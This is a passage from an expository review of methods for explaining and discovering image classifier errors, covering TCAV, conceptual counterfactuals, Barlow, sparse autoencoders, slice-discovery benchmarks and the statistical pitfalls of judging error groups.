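Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went much further in *FailSAE*, a study of CLIP's own errors as a classifier. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an embedding from a small number of active components, and obtained 49,152 directions. For each image, they fed the 300 most active directions to a small neural network, which predicted whether CLIP's answer was right with an AUC of 0.814 on ImageNet. Predicting from the raw embeddings gave the worst results of all the variants they tried.

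This suggests that information about errors is spread over many directions, although part of the task was to recognise images that the team had deliberately corrupted or attacked. The more accurate predictor is also more complex. Its five layers let it combine directions in ways that no single vector or caption could describe.

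## The case for concepts inside the model

Domino and the failure-direction method both use CLIP to describe a classifier's errors. CLIP can separate white cats on grass from other cats even if the classifier has no internal feature for grass. Researchers who work with concepts inside the model want explanations based on the numbers that the classifier itself computes, because only those numbers can affect its answer.

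Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, compare concepts to a Rosetta Stone because concepts link a network's internal activity to words that people understand. Supervised methods test whether the network represents concepts that a person has chosen, so they may miss an important concept that nobody thought to include. Unsupervised methods look for recurring patterns in the network's activity, which a person then has to name, though some patterns may have no meaning that people can recognize.

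Working inside the model seems more useful for explaining errors than for finding them. When Jain and colleagues ranked images with the classifier's own embedding, the order was close to sorting by confidence.

### What TCAV measures

Kim and colleagues introduced concept vectors and a test called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To learn the vector *v* for stripes, a user trains a linear classifier to separate photos of striped things from random photos, using their embeddings at one layer of the network. The classifier's normal vector, scaled to length 1, is *v*. The photos don't have to come from the network's training data, and in one test 30 photos per concept from a search engine were enough.

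TCAV then measures how the score for a class responds to the concept. If *h*(*z*) is the network's score for "zebra" when the embedding is *z*, the sensitivity for one picture is

*S* = ∇*h*(*z*) · *v*,

the rate at which the score rises as the embedding moves along *v*. With a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *S* is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so slightly more stripes would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score for the class is the share of its pictures with a positive *S*. If 170 of 200 zebra photos have one, the score is 0.85. Only the sign counts, so a concept that raises every score a little gets the same result as one that raises every score a lot.

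Any two sets of photos produce a vector, but it may be meaningless. Kim's team therefore repeats the procedure with different random photos, typically 500 times, and keeps a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This check removed a result in which dots had seemed important for zebras.

To test TCAV against a known answer, the team wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture itself. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the share of wrong captions rose. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. People who looked at heatmaps from these networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered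 more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases (1) as moderate (2). For grade 1, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. This fits the error, and a doctor who saw the result wanted the network to give those aneurysms less weight. But the score covers all pictures of a grade, whether the network graded them correctly or not, so it can't show which mistakes the aneurysms explain.

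### Explaining a single mistake

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) start from one misclassified picture and look for a small, realistic change in its concepts that would correct the answer. In their example, a network labels a zebra as an African hunting dog. Adding stripes or removing polka dots would make "zebra" more likely. They make these changes to the picture's embedding rather than to the picture itself.

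The method has five steps:

1. Build a concept bank. For everyday photos, the team chose 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. They trained an SVM for each concept on 100 images with it and 100 without it. Two of the SVMs were less than 70% accurate on held-out images, so the team dropped those concepts.
2. Define a unit of each concept. One unit of redness is the largest amount of redness, as measured by its SVM, in the images used to learn it.
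3. For the misclassified picture, set limits on how much of each concept the method may add or remove.
4. Search for the amounts that best correct the answer.
5. Rank the concepts by amount. A positive amount means that adding the concept would help, and a negative amount that removing it would.

For an embedding *z*, let *cᵢ* be one unit of concept *i* and *wᵢ* the amount added. The search minimises

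loss(*z* + Σ *wᵢcᵢ*) + α Σ |*wᵢ*| + β‖*w*‖,

with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. The loss falls as the correct class becomes more probable. The α term is the sparsity penalty. It grows with every amount added or removed, which pushes most amounts to zero and keeps the explanation short.

The limits stop the method from explaining a mistake by adding something that is already in the picture. If a concept's SVM detects the concept in the picture, the method can't add any more of it. Otherwise, the total can't exceed the largest amount seen in the training examples. If the SVM's value for the picture is −2 and the largest value seen was 8, the limit is (8 + 2) / 8 = 1.25 units. The method also can't remove a concept that is absent.

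Suppose the correct class trails by 1 point. A full unit of stripes would add 2 points to its lead and a full unit of water 1.5, but the picture already shows water. The new lead is

−1 + 2 × stripes + 1.5 × water.

Water must stay at zero, so the explanation is "stripes", and adding slightly more than half a unit of stripes corrects the mistake. The sparsity penalty alone would also favour stripes here, because correcting the mistake with water would take two thirds of a unit. If a unit of water added 3 points, the penalty would favour water, and only the limit would rule it out.

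The actual search would add more than half a unit, because the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. With the team's settings and only two classes, it would add stripes up to the limit of 1.25. The amounts are therefore useful for ranking concepts, but they don't measure how close the picture was to being classified correctly.

### Twenty models with planted correlations

Abid and colleagues tested the method on 20 models that classify cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each model's training set, one animal always appeared with the same concept, such as dogs with snow. The model trained on dogs in snow recognised 76% of dogs with snow but only 12% of dogs without it. For each model, the team took 50 misclassified pictures of the animal without the concept and checked whether the method ranked that concept in its top three.

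| Method | Planted concept in the top three |
|---|---|
| Conceptual counterfactuals | 95% |
| The same, testing one concept at a time | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 73% |
| Conceptual counterfactuals on a control model | 4% |
| Random choice | 2% |
| TCAV's sensitivity for a single picture | 0.3% |

The control model, trained without a planted correlation, shows that the method usually doesn't just name whatever is missing from a picture. On birds, however, it named water for 66% of the control model's mistakes. The comparison with CoCoX is less certain because the team found no published code and had to write their own version.

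Testing one concept at a time worked nearly as well overall, but it found the chair in only 36% of the mistakes on dogs, compared with 98% for the full method. The limits helped when the team planted two companions at once, beds and water. When a picture already showed one of them, the simpler version still suggested both, while the full method lowered the score of the one already present.

The test suits the method well because the team retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18 and learned the concept vectors from the embedding that feeds it. Adding one unit of the "building" vector to that embedding changes the class scores by the same amount for every picture, so the method can largely recover the planted correlation from the last layer's weights. In a further test with weaker correlations, the method still found the companion in most of the 20 cases once about 20% of the training pictures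 showed it.

A concept that would correct a mistake also did not necessarily cause it. The method named "building" for every misclassified elephant. Yet the model recognised 82% of elephants pictured with a building and 72% of those pictured without one, in samples of 50 pictures each. At those rates, about two thirds of the mistakes would probably have happened even with a building in the picture.

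### Skin photos and X-rays

Abid and colleagues next tried the method on a network that sorts skin photos into 114 conditions with 20% accuracy. They added eight concepts to the bank, including dark skin, skin hair and several kinds of blur. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training set had 259 photos of the lightest skin types and only 24 of the darkest. The network misclassified 24 test photos of this condition on dark skin, and for 23 of them "dark skin" was among the three concepts whose removal would most help correct the prediction. For other photos, the method identified blur, too much hair or too little zoom. A dermatologist found these explanations plausible.

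The X-ray study took a collapsed-lung detector trained on frontal films from one hospital and tested it on films from another, which included side views. The team sampled 150 misclassified side views, and for all of them, "lateral view" was the concept whose removal would most help correct the error.

Both findings match known gaps in the training data, but neither study had a control model like the one in the animal test. Testing the method on a network trained on equal numbers of images of light and dark skin would show how often it wrongly attributes errors to dark skin. The method also returned "water" and "ashcan" for some skin photos, probably because their vectors resemble those of certain skin textures. The team expects users to discard such concepts, but wrong concepts are harder to discard when they are plausible.

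### When the right concept is missing

The method can name only concepts that are in the bank. To see what happens otherwise, the team repeated the animal test after removing the planted concept. These are the five highest-ranked concepts in four of the cases:

| Planted concept, now missing | Highest-ranked concepts |
|---|---|
| Dogs with beds | Sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Cats with keyboards | Cat, computer, inside arm, paper, faucet |
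| Dogs with snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Cats with mirrors | Inside arm, headlight, door frame, countertop, bathtub |

Abid and colleagues regard these as useful hints. That is fair for the bed and the keyboard, but a developer would need luck to infer snow from a mountain, a car and a headlight. The method also does not indicate when the right concept is missing, because it only ranks the concepts in the bank.

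### Barlow's decision trees

Barlow, the method in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), takes its features from a robust network, so it needs no concept bank. A robust network is trained to give the right answer even after the most harmful small change to each picture. A single number in the embedding just before such a network's output often responds to something a person can recognise. To show what a number responds to, Barlow displays the pictures for which it is highest, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the pictures altered to raise the number further.

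To explain errors, Barlow takes all pictures with one true label, or all pictures to which the classifier gave one label. The first grouping reveals what the classifier misses and the second its false alarms. Barlow keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether an answer is wrong. It then trains a decision tree of at most three levels, which splits the pictures by yes-or-no questions such as "Is feature 1456 below 0.364?" It ranks the resulting groups by

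error rate × share of all errors that fall in the group,

which for any one set of pictures gives the same order as PlaneSpot's rule.

A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of purses. Feature 1456 appeared to respond to buckles, and the purse images where it was low had an error rate of 41.8% and accounted for 64% of the errors. These figures imply that slightly under half of the purses were in this group and that the error rate on the rest was about 21%. Of the classifier's "Rhodesian ridgeback" answers, 20.9% were wrong, rising to 31.8% when a feature for dog collars was low. Singla and colleagues call the collar a spurious correlation, but they regard the buckle as a real part of a purse that the classifier weights too heavily. A person has to make that distinction, because the tree only shows that low values of a feature go along with errors.

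Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft tried Barlow on two groups of pictures each. All of them could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could describe them for both. The team had picked the first group from a set with easy features, though. One participant noticed that a feature used for seat belts looked like a hair detector. Some difficulties came from features that combined two things, such as sky and wires.

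The participants examined the robust network itself, so the features were its own. Singla and colleagues point out that for any other classifier, the features describe the data and may play no part in how that classifier works. The purse example shows that a ResNet-50 does worse on images where a different network detects no buckle. In such cases, Barlow has the same weakness as methods that rely on CLIP.

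### Features without a concept list

Sparse autoencoders learn features from the network under test, without a list. A network can represent more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept its own direction, so a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It turns an embedding *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* from that list:

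*z* = max(0, *Ax* + *a*),  *x̂* = *Bz* + *b*.

It learns the matrices *A* and *B* and the offsets *a* and *b* by minimising

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*zⱼ*|.

The first term measures how much the copy differs from the original. The second is the same kind of sparsity penalty that Abid and colleagues use. A variant called TopK keeps only the *k* largest numbers. A person names a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly.

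Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features match categories that people use. Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, a large image network, 479 features almost perfectly matched a higher-level category of ImageNet classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. Random directions produced six matches and DINOv2's original coordinates none. Some features therefore do capture human categories, but 479 is only about 0.1% of the 491,520 features. A sparse autoencoder can also lose information. A linear classifier trained on the sparse features of a ResNet labelled 78.3% of ImageNet's validation photos correctly, compared with 80.1% for one trained on the original embedding. For DINOv2, the sparse features did slightly better than the original.

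Researchers have begun to use such features to study errors. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes a feature that responded to hands and was linked to detections of knives and phones, even when those objects were unclear or absent. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) applies the idea to networks that outline tumours in scans. A small classifier uses the network's internal concepts, many of which match clinical terms, to predict whether the outline is wrong.

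Ma and colleagues, whose sparse autoencoder predicts CLIP's errors, also compared the 1,000 features most often active in correct answers with the 1,000 most often active in incorrect ones. For correct answers, 703 of the features were specific to a class, and the rest were ambiguous or related to style. Only 586 were class-specific for ordinary mistakes, and 616 for mistakes on corrupted images. When corruption made CLIP fail on sports cars, for example, a feature for open convertibles was no longer among the top 1,000. A shortage of class-specific features is a plausible account of how CLIP fails in general, but a picture with few signs of its class is almost by definition hard to classify. The comparison also doesn't name a concept that a particular group of errors shares.

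Many of the features also lack a clear meaning. Ma's team examined the 2,458 most strongly active ones by hand and found a consistent class concept in 25.5%, though some of the others may represent styles or textures.

### Aircraft parts that matter and features that don't

A feature may respond to landing gear without affecting the classifier's answer. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on a classifier that sorts photos into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last feature layer divides each photo into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, and Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the patches. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings, and took the 50 patches that activated each one most strongly.

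In one test, Sharma blurred the photo around each patch. In the other, Sharma left the photo unchanged, set the feature to zero across the whole grid, and ran the rest of the classifier.

| Change | Average drop in the correct class's score | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring a 3 × 3 region around the patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blurring a random 3 × 3 region | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Suppressing the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
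| Suppressing a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

The features pointed to regions that mattered, but no single feature was decisive. Sharma attributes this to the classifier spreading its evidence over many features and regions. The two changes also differ greatly in size, since blurring nine of the 49 patches removes every detail in them, whereas suppression removes one feature in 8,192. Some random regions will have contained sky, so part of the difference in the blurring test may only show that aircraft parts matter more than background.

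The result gives anyone explaining errors a reason not to treat a feature's best-matching pictures as proof that the classifier relies on that feature. However, the study covers eight hand-picked features of one network, and the classifier was probably right about most of these photos. Suppressing one feature might matter more for a photo where two classes are nearly tied.

### Circuits of concepts

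Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, removed several concepts at once. They used cross-layer transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn how features in earlier layers contribute to later ones. This produces a circuit, a graph whose nodes are features and whose links have measured strengths. The strength of the link from feature *s* to feature *t* is

(share of images in which both are active) × (output vector of *s* · input vector of *t*).

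For each of 50 ImageNet classes, the team took the ten concepts most strongly linked to the class and replaced each concept's activity with its average. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. Replacing random concepts did not lower it. Accuracy also fell from 70% to 44% for a standard vision transformer, and from 76% to 62% for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The networks and methods differ from Sharma's, but the large drops fit the idea that evidence is spread over several features and that removing one at a time underestimates their effect.

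Chen and colleagues also used the circuits to look for spurious correlations without a concept list. They started from the feature with the most influence on a class and looked for features that are strongly linked to it but rarely active with it in pictures of that class. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, they found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Earlier research had already reported both correlations, which supports the method, although two classes are a small test. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar check on seven ImageNet classes with known spurious correlations, in which the circuits consistently contained the known feature.

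However, the rule Chen's team uses can mistake a correlation for a cause. It treats a concept as causal if its link is strong and it is often active together with the class. The team combined images from three datasets to reduce the influence of any one dataset's peculiarities, but some things appear together everywhere, such as chest drains and collapsed lungs. If a network relies on drains, the rule would probably classify them as a causal sign of the disease.

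## Does a coherent group of errors show a real weakness?

An algorithm designed to find errors will return a group of them, and people who look at twenty pictures will usually find something that most of them share. Sceptics argue that both would happen even if the classifier had no weakness. A failure hypothesis is a claim about every image that fits its description, but a group chosen for its errors leaves out most of the matching images that the classifier gets right.

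### Ten zebras out of a hundred

An example from Plumb and colleagues shows how a coherent group of errors can suggest a weakness that isn't there. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 photos of zebras with people right, and a tool returns only the other ten. The group is perfectly coherent, and the classifier's accuracy on it is 0%. But if the classifier is also right on 90% of zebras in general, it performs no worse on zebras with people.

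Adding some correct answers to the group reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A group with the ten errors and 30 of the correctly classified photos would have an accuracy of 75%, still 15 points too low.

Similarly, researchers using Waterbirds credit a method for finding the landbirds photographed over water. Konforti and colleagues report that about 80% of these photos were classified correctly in their experiments. Their method, CB-SLICE, builds groups only from misclassified images, so every group has an accuracy of zero, regardless of how often the classifier is right on all the images that fit the group's description.

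*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes the fault as incompleteness, because a discovered slice usually holds only some of the examples that match its name. Its tool, SemSlicer, starts from a description and tries to gather every matching example, whether or not the model classified it correctly. The paper treats the two kinds of tool as complementary, since slice discovery can suggest hypotheses that SemSlicer can then test.

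### Two hundred groups of forty

Chance produces false weaknesses too. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% on every kind of image, and a tool divides the validation set into 200 groups of 40. Each group should contain about four errors, but the number will vary. The probability that a group contains eight or more is

1 − Σ C(40, *k*) · 0.1^*k* · 0.9^(40 − *k*) ≈ 0.042, summed over *k* = 0 to 7,

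where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images from 40. About eight of the 200 groups will therefore score 80% or less by luck. A tool that ranks groups by error rate puts those eight at the top of its list.

*Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives the general rule. If each of *m* independent tests has a probability α of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is

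1 − (1 − α)^*m*.

With the usual α of 0.05, this is 64% for 20 tests and almost 100% for 200.

Statisticians can correct for the number of tests, but doing so makes real weaknesses harder to detect. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides α by *m*. With 200 groups, a result then needs a probability below 0.00025, which here means at least 13 errors in a group of 40. Groups with the normal error rate almost never reach 13 by chance. But a group with a true error rate of 20%, twice the normal rate, would reach it only about 4% of the time, so the test would miss nearly all weaknesses of that size.

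*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) searched tables of census and credit card data and compared Bonferroni's correction with two alternatives. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of findings that are false. Alpha-investing tests the slices in order, using part of an error allowance on each test and regaining some with each discovery, so it benefits from testing the most suspicious slices first.

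Larger groups also give stronger evidence. *FreaAI* (2021) uses a p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad by chance, as a first sanity check and notes that the check favours larger slices. In the example above, 80% accuracy is unremarkable for one group of 40 among 200, but it would almost never occur by chance in a group of 400.

None of these corrections helps with the zebras. If the classifier errs on 10% of images, the probability that ten images chosen in advance are all errors is one in ten billion, so the group would pass even the strictest test. But this calculation assumes the images were chosen without reference to the errors, and the tool used the errors to choose them.

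### Testing on new images

Held-out testing deals with both problems. The user writes down the description, collects new images that fit it without looking at the classifier's answers, and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. The classifier would be about 90% accurate on new photos of zebras with people, which would indicate that the supposed weakness was not real.

Testing on new images would also rule out most of the eight groups that were flagged by chance. Each has the same 4% chance as before of scoring 80% or less on 40 new images, so on average about 0.3 false alarms would remain. The user would have eight hypotheses to test instead of 200, so any correction for multiple tests could be much milder.

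An adequate test needs a new sample that includes the matching images the classifier gets right. Rerunning the discovery tool on new images and looking at its top group doesn't provide this, because the tool would again pick out the errors. Finding the matching images is the hard part, since ordinary datasets don't record details such as whether a zebra is alone.

### Planted failures in SpotCheck

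Researchers can count how many real weaknesses a tool finds, and how many false ones it reports, only if they know all of the classifier's weaknesses. Plumb and colleagues built such classifiers with SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of squares, circles, rectangles and text in varying colours, sizes and textures. They train a ResNet-18 to detect whether a picture contains a square. SpotCheck mislabels training pictures that have certain combinations of features, such as a square with a blue circle on a grey background, so the network learns to misclassify pictures with those combinations.

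The team made 100 such test cases, each with one to three planted weaknesses. They checked that each network was about 99% accurate outside the planted groups and close to 0% inside them. Each tool could return up to ten groups per network.

A returned group belongs to a planted weakness if at least 80% of its images come from it. The tool has found the weakness if the groups that belong to it together cover at least 80% of its images. Two scores follow from these rules:

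- The discovery rate is the share of planted weaknesses that the tool found.
- The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted weakness.

Suppose a network has two planted weaknesses, the first with 100 images, and a tool returns three separate groups. One group has 50 images, 45 of them from the first weakness, and another has 45 images, 40 of them from the first weakness. Both groups belong to that weakness and together cover 85% of it, so the tool has found it. The third group has 30 images, with 12 from the first weakness and none from the second, so it belongs to neither. The discovery rate is one half because the tool found one of the two weaknesses, and the false discovery rate is one third because one of the three groups matches no weakness.

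Plumb's team also planted weaknesses in networks trained on photos from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Such a network might learn to detect animals but fail on zebras, or on elephants with people. The team lowered both 80% thresholds to 50% because real photos are harder.

| Method | Found, synthetic pictures | False discoveries, synthetic pictures | Found, COCO photos |
|---|---|---|---|
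| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The false discovery rates are weaker evidence against the sceptics than they seem, because the test made false groups unusually easy to avoid. When a network fails on every image in a planted group, there are no correct answers for a tool to omit, so the zebra problem can't arise. And a network that is 99% accurate elsewhere makes few stray errors that could form a false group. The team couldn't calculate a false discovery rate for COCO, because networks trained on real photos also have weaknesses that nobody planted.

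SpotCheck gives more evidence about the weaknesses that tools miss. Even with the lower thresholds, the best tool found fewer than half of the weaknesses planted in the COCO networks. On the synthetic pictures, when a network had more weaknesses, all four tools found a smaller share of them and returned more false groups. All except Spotlight were also worse at finding more specific weaknesses, defined by seven features instead of five. Discovery also declined on COCO when weaknesses were more numerous or more specific. For example, weaknesses involving elephants with people were harder to find than those involving zebras.

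Many of the misses happened because a tool merged several weaknesses into one group. A person looking at such a group might see no pattern, or might describe one weakness and overlook the others. Domino's own benchmark planted only one weakness per network, so it could not reveal this problem, and its results may have been too favourable.

Planted weaknesses also may not represent natural ones well. Wrong training labels teach a network to give the wrong answer, whereas a network with a natural weakness may only have low confidence. On COCO, the networks learned all the intended weaknesses in only 65 of 90 cases, and the scores in the table come from those 65.

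### Fifteen readers and sixty slices

Johnson and colleagues ran a user study to test whether people correctly described a network's natural weaknesses. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on COCO and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four sets of randomly chosen errors for comparison, which made 60 slices.

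Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices without knowing where each one came from. For each slice, the student saw 20 photos with the errors outlined in red, wrote down one group on which the network seemed to do badly, and selected the photos in that group. The study produced 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

To test a hypothesis, the team used CLIP to rank photos of the object by their similarity to the description. They checked the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, following written rules and without knowing which tool had produced the slice. They then compared the network's accuracy on these photos with its accuracy on the 100 photos closest to a plain prompt such as "a photo of broccoli". A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching photos.

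For 44 hypotheses, the team found fewer than 15 matching photos and left them out. Among the other 136, these were the results:

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Photos that fitted the student's description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. PlaneSpot's slices were as easy to describe as Domino's and about as coherent, yet half of the resulting hypotheses were wrong.

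The team also looked for a link between coherence and correctness among the individual hypotheses from the two tools. The number of matching photos had a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the performance gap and 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted the description, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. The study had fewer than 90 hypotheses, so it can't rule out a modest link, but a strong one would have shown up.

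Johnson and colleagues suspect that the tools themselves cause this. A method that rewards high error tends to pick an unrepresentative sample from a group, and those photos can share a description even if the rest of the group is not difficult. This is the same as the zebra problem, but with real photos and natural errors.

The students often disagreed about what they saw. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one showing broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. The team counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators did, so a stricter rule would have shown even less agreement. The name given to a slice therefore depends a good deal on who describes it, though differing descriptions aren't necessarily wrong, since one set of photos can overlap with several weak groups.

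### How much depends on the test

The number of correct hypotheses also depends on how the matching photos are found. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views of an object first, and these are often easier to classify. The network recognised 88% of the broccoli in the 100 photos closest to the plain prompt, but only 58% of all the broccoli in the test set. A description that merely retrieved ordinary broccoli photos could therefore produce a 30-point gap and count as correct.

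The team had compared two CLIP samples so that this bias would affect both sides. They also tried two other methods:

| Photos tested | Compared with | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description | Photos closest to the object's name | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Closest to the description | All photos of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Closer to the description than to the object's name | All photos of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% |

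The three sources rank in the same order in every row, and Domino's advantage over random errors is always significant. But the share of Domino's hypotheses that count as correct ranges from 53% to 89%. In a small trial with five descriptions, the network correctly classified 47% of the matching photos found with the first search method and 30% of those found with the contrastive method in the last row. Changing only the search method moved accuracy by 17 points, almost as much as the 20-point threshold.

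The threshold is a matter of choice, and the study would count a group with a true gap of 15 points as a wrong hypothesis even though the weakness is real. Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds from 10 to 40 points, and Domino beat random errors each time. Verdicts on individual hypotheses are less reliable. With only 15 matching photos, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 12 points, so some hypotheses will have passed or failed by luck. The photos also came from the test set that the tools had searched, so a sample could include errors that the student had already seen.

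The study's small size limits how far its results extend, since the hypotheses come from one network, five kinds of object and 15 students with some training in machine learning. Such students are well suited to judging everyday photos, but a radiologist looking at X-rays might recognise patterns that a student would miss and rule out descriptions that make no medical sense.

Students who saw only random errors were still right 35% of the time, which suggests that even unsorted errors contain clues. The study doesn't show how often a description written without seeing any errors would pass the same test, though that comparison would have been useful.

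### The defenders' reply

Defenders of these tools can accept most of this criticism. Without a tool, a developer would probably look through a pile of errors, and Domino doubled the share of correct hypotheses over that approach on the study's main measure. A developer who tested ten hypotheses from Domino could expect about seven to hold up, compared with three or four from random errors. If each test takes no more than 80 photos, a tool that is wrong a quarter of the time can still save work.

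This argument depends on someone running the test. Some newer methods build a check into the search. Zhang and colleagues' method looks for errors that become more common as images fit a description better. They warn that a high error rate can come from noisy grouping or from a vision-language model that wrongly matches images to descriptions. Their check guards against some false matches, but it uses the same images from which the method drew some of its hypotheses.

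Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, made testing the core of the search. Their system, AdaVision, works in rounds:

1. The user describes a group of images in words.
2. AdaVision uses CLIP to retrieve matching pictures from LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned web images.
3. The user marks a small number of the classifier's answers as right or wrong.
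4. AdaVision uses these marks to steer the next retrieval towards pictures that are likely to fail, and the user can refine the description.

AdaVision shows the user correct answers as well as errors from the start, so the user can reject a bad hypothesis after the first few pictures. When a group yields nothing new, a language model suggests other descriptions to try. However, the later rounds bring back part of the selection effect because AdaVision deliberately looks for failures. The error rate in those rounds is a poor estimate of the error rate for the whole group, which still has to be measured on a fresh sample.

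*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* reports that the groups people found with AdaVision had failure rates two to three times as high as the groups found by automatic methods that cluster errors. This comparison doesn't show whether the clustered groups were harder than ordinary images, so we can't tell from it how many of them were real weaknesses.

Part of the difference may come from the descriptions. Johnson's students looked at the slices and wrote their own descriptions. Johnson and colleagues note that Gao's team used a model to describe each slice and found that such models often produce nonsense.

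AdaVision's advantage depends on a person judging pictures in every round. It also finds only the groups that a user or a language model proposes. Methods that start from real errors were supposed to remove that limit.

### Measuring coherence without labels

Other researchers have tried to improve the groups themselves. Benchmarks such as Domino's measure coherence by comparing a tool's slices with groups that someone has already labelled. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* proposes a measure that needs no such labels. It connects each image to its *k* nearest neighbours in an embedding and sets *qᵢⱼ* to 1 if image *j* is one of the neighbours of image *i*, and to 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice *S* is

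MC(*S*) = (1 / |*S*|) Σ *qᵢⱼ*, summed over all pairs in *S*,

where |*S*| is the number of images in the slice. If each image has ten neighbours and, on average, six of them are also in the slice, the compactness is 6. The measure depends only on who is next to whom, so a slice can score well even if it stretches across the embedding in a long curve.

The accompanying method, MCSD, gives each image a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 and maximises

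Σ *wᵢℓᵢ* + λ Σ *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*, subject to Σ *wᵢ* ≤ α*n*,

where *ℓᵢ* is the loss on image *i*, *n* is the number of images and α limits the size of the slice. The first sum rewards errors and the second rewards compactness, with λ setting the balance. On Domino's benchmark, MCSD reached a precision-at-10 of 47.4% for spurious correlations, 61.1% for rare subtypes and 60.6% for wrong labels. Domino scored 36.2%, 52.5% and 51.7%. These figures are better evidence for MCSD than its high compactness scores, since compactness is what it maximises.

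The paper also checked whether compactness agrees with precision. The two measures ranked the four tested methods in the same order for rare subtypes and wrong labels, but ranked Domino and Spotlight in opposite order for correlations. This supports compactness as a measure of coherence, but coherence did not predict correct hypotheses in the user study.

In a chest X-ray experiment, a network recognised 45.5% of ill patients overall but 31.5% of those in MCSD's slice. The sampled films in the slice were all frontal views, while the films of ill patients in general included other views. Domino's slice had the same accuracy but a compactness of 1.53, compared with 4.70 for MCSD's, so MCSD's slice is much easier to describe. But frontal films are the standard view, so "frontal" may fit most ill patients, including many whom the network recognised. A developer would have to calculate the accuracy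 on all frontal films before calling the frontal view a weakness. For healthy patients, the sampled films were all side views, which would need the same check.

Konforti and colleagues use a different score to decide which slices a developer should look at first:

SI = ρ · ½ · [*M* + (1 + *C*) / 2].

Here *M* is 1 if the classifier gives every image in the slice the same wrong label, and falls towards 0 as the wrong labels become more varied. *C* is the average cosine similarity between the images' concept scores and the centre of the slice. The factor ρ lowers the score of very small slices. The score helps to separate a consistent confusion from a mixture of chance errors. But CB-SLICE uses only the errors, so if the classifier had called all ten of the misclassified zebras "horse", they could score highly despite the 90 correct photos. The team judged slices that matched no known weakness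 only by looking at examples.

### Tools for checking by eye

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool and cites the user study's findings as a reason to let experts revise slices and test their own ideas. The tool clusters an object detector's errors, then adds correct detections that lie close to each cluster so that it can report each slice's precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds). A language model writes an explanation of each slice, and the user can edit the text, select a region on a map of the errors or search for a description.

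Six engineers and researchers with experience in automated driving tried it. In a slice of cars at airports, one of them noticed that the detector had found a real car that the person labelling the photo had missed. Other slices also seemed to contain inconsistent labels. Such a group is coherent and its errors share a cause, but the fault is in the dataset's labels, and retraining the detector to match them would make it worse.

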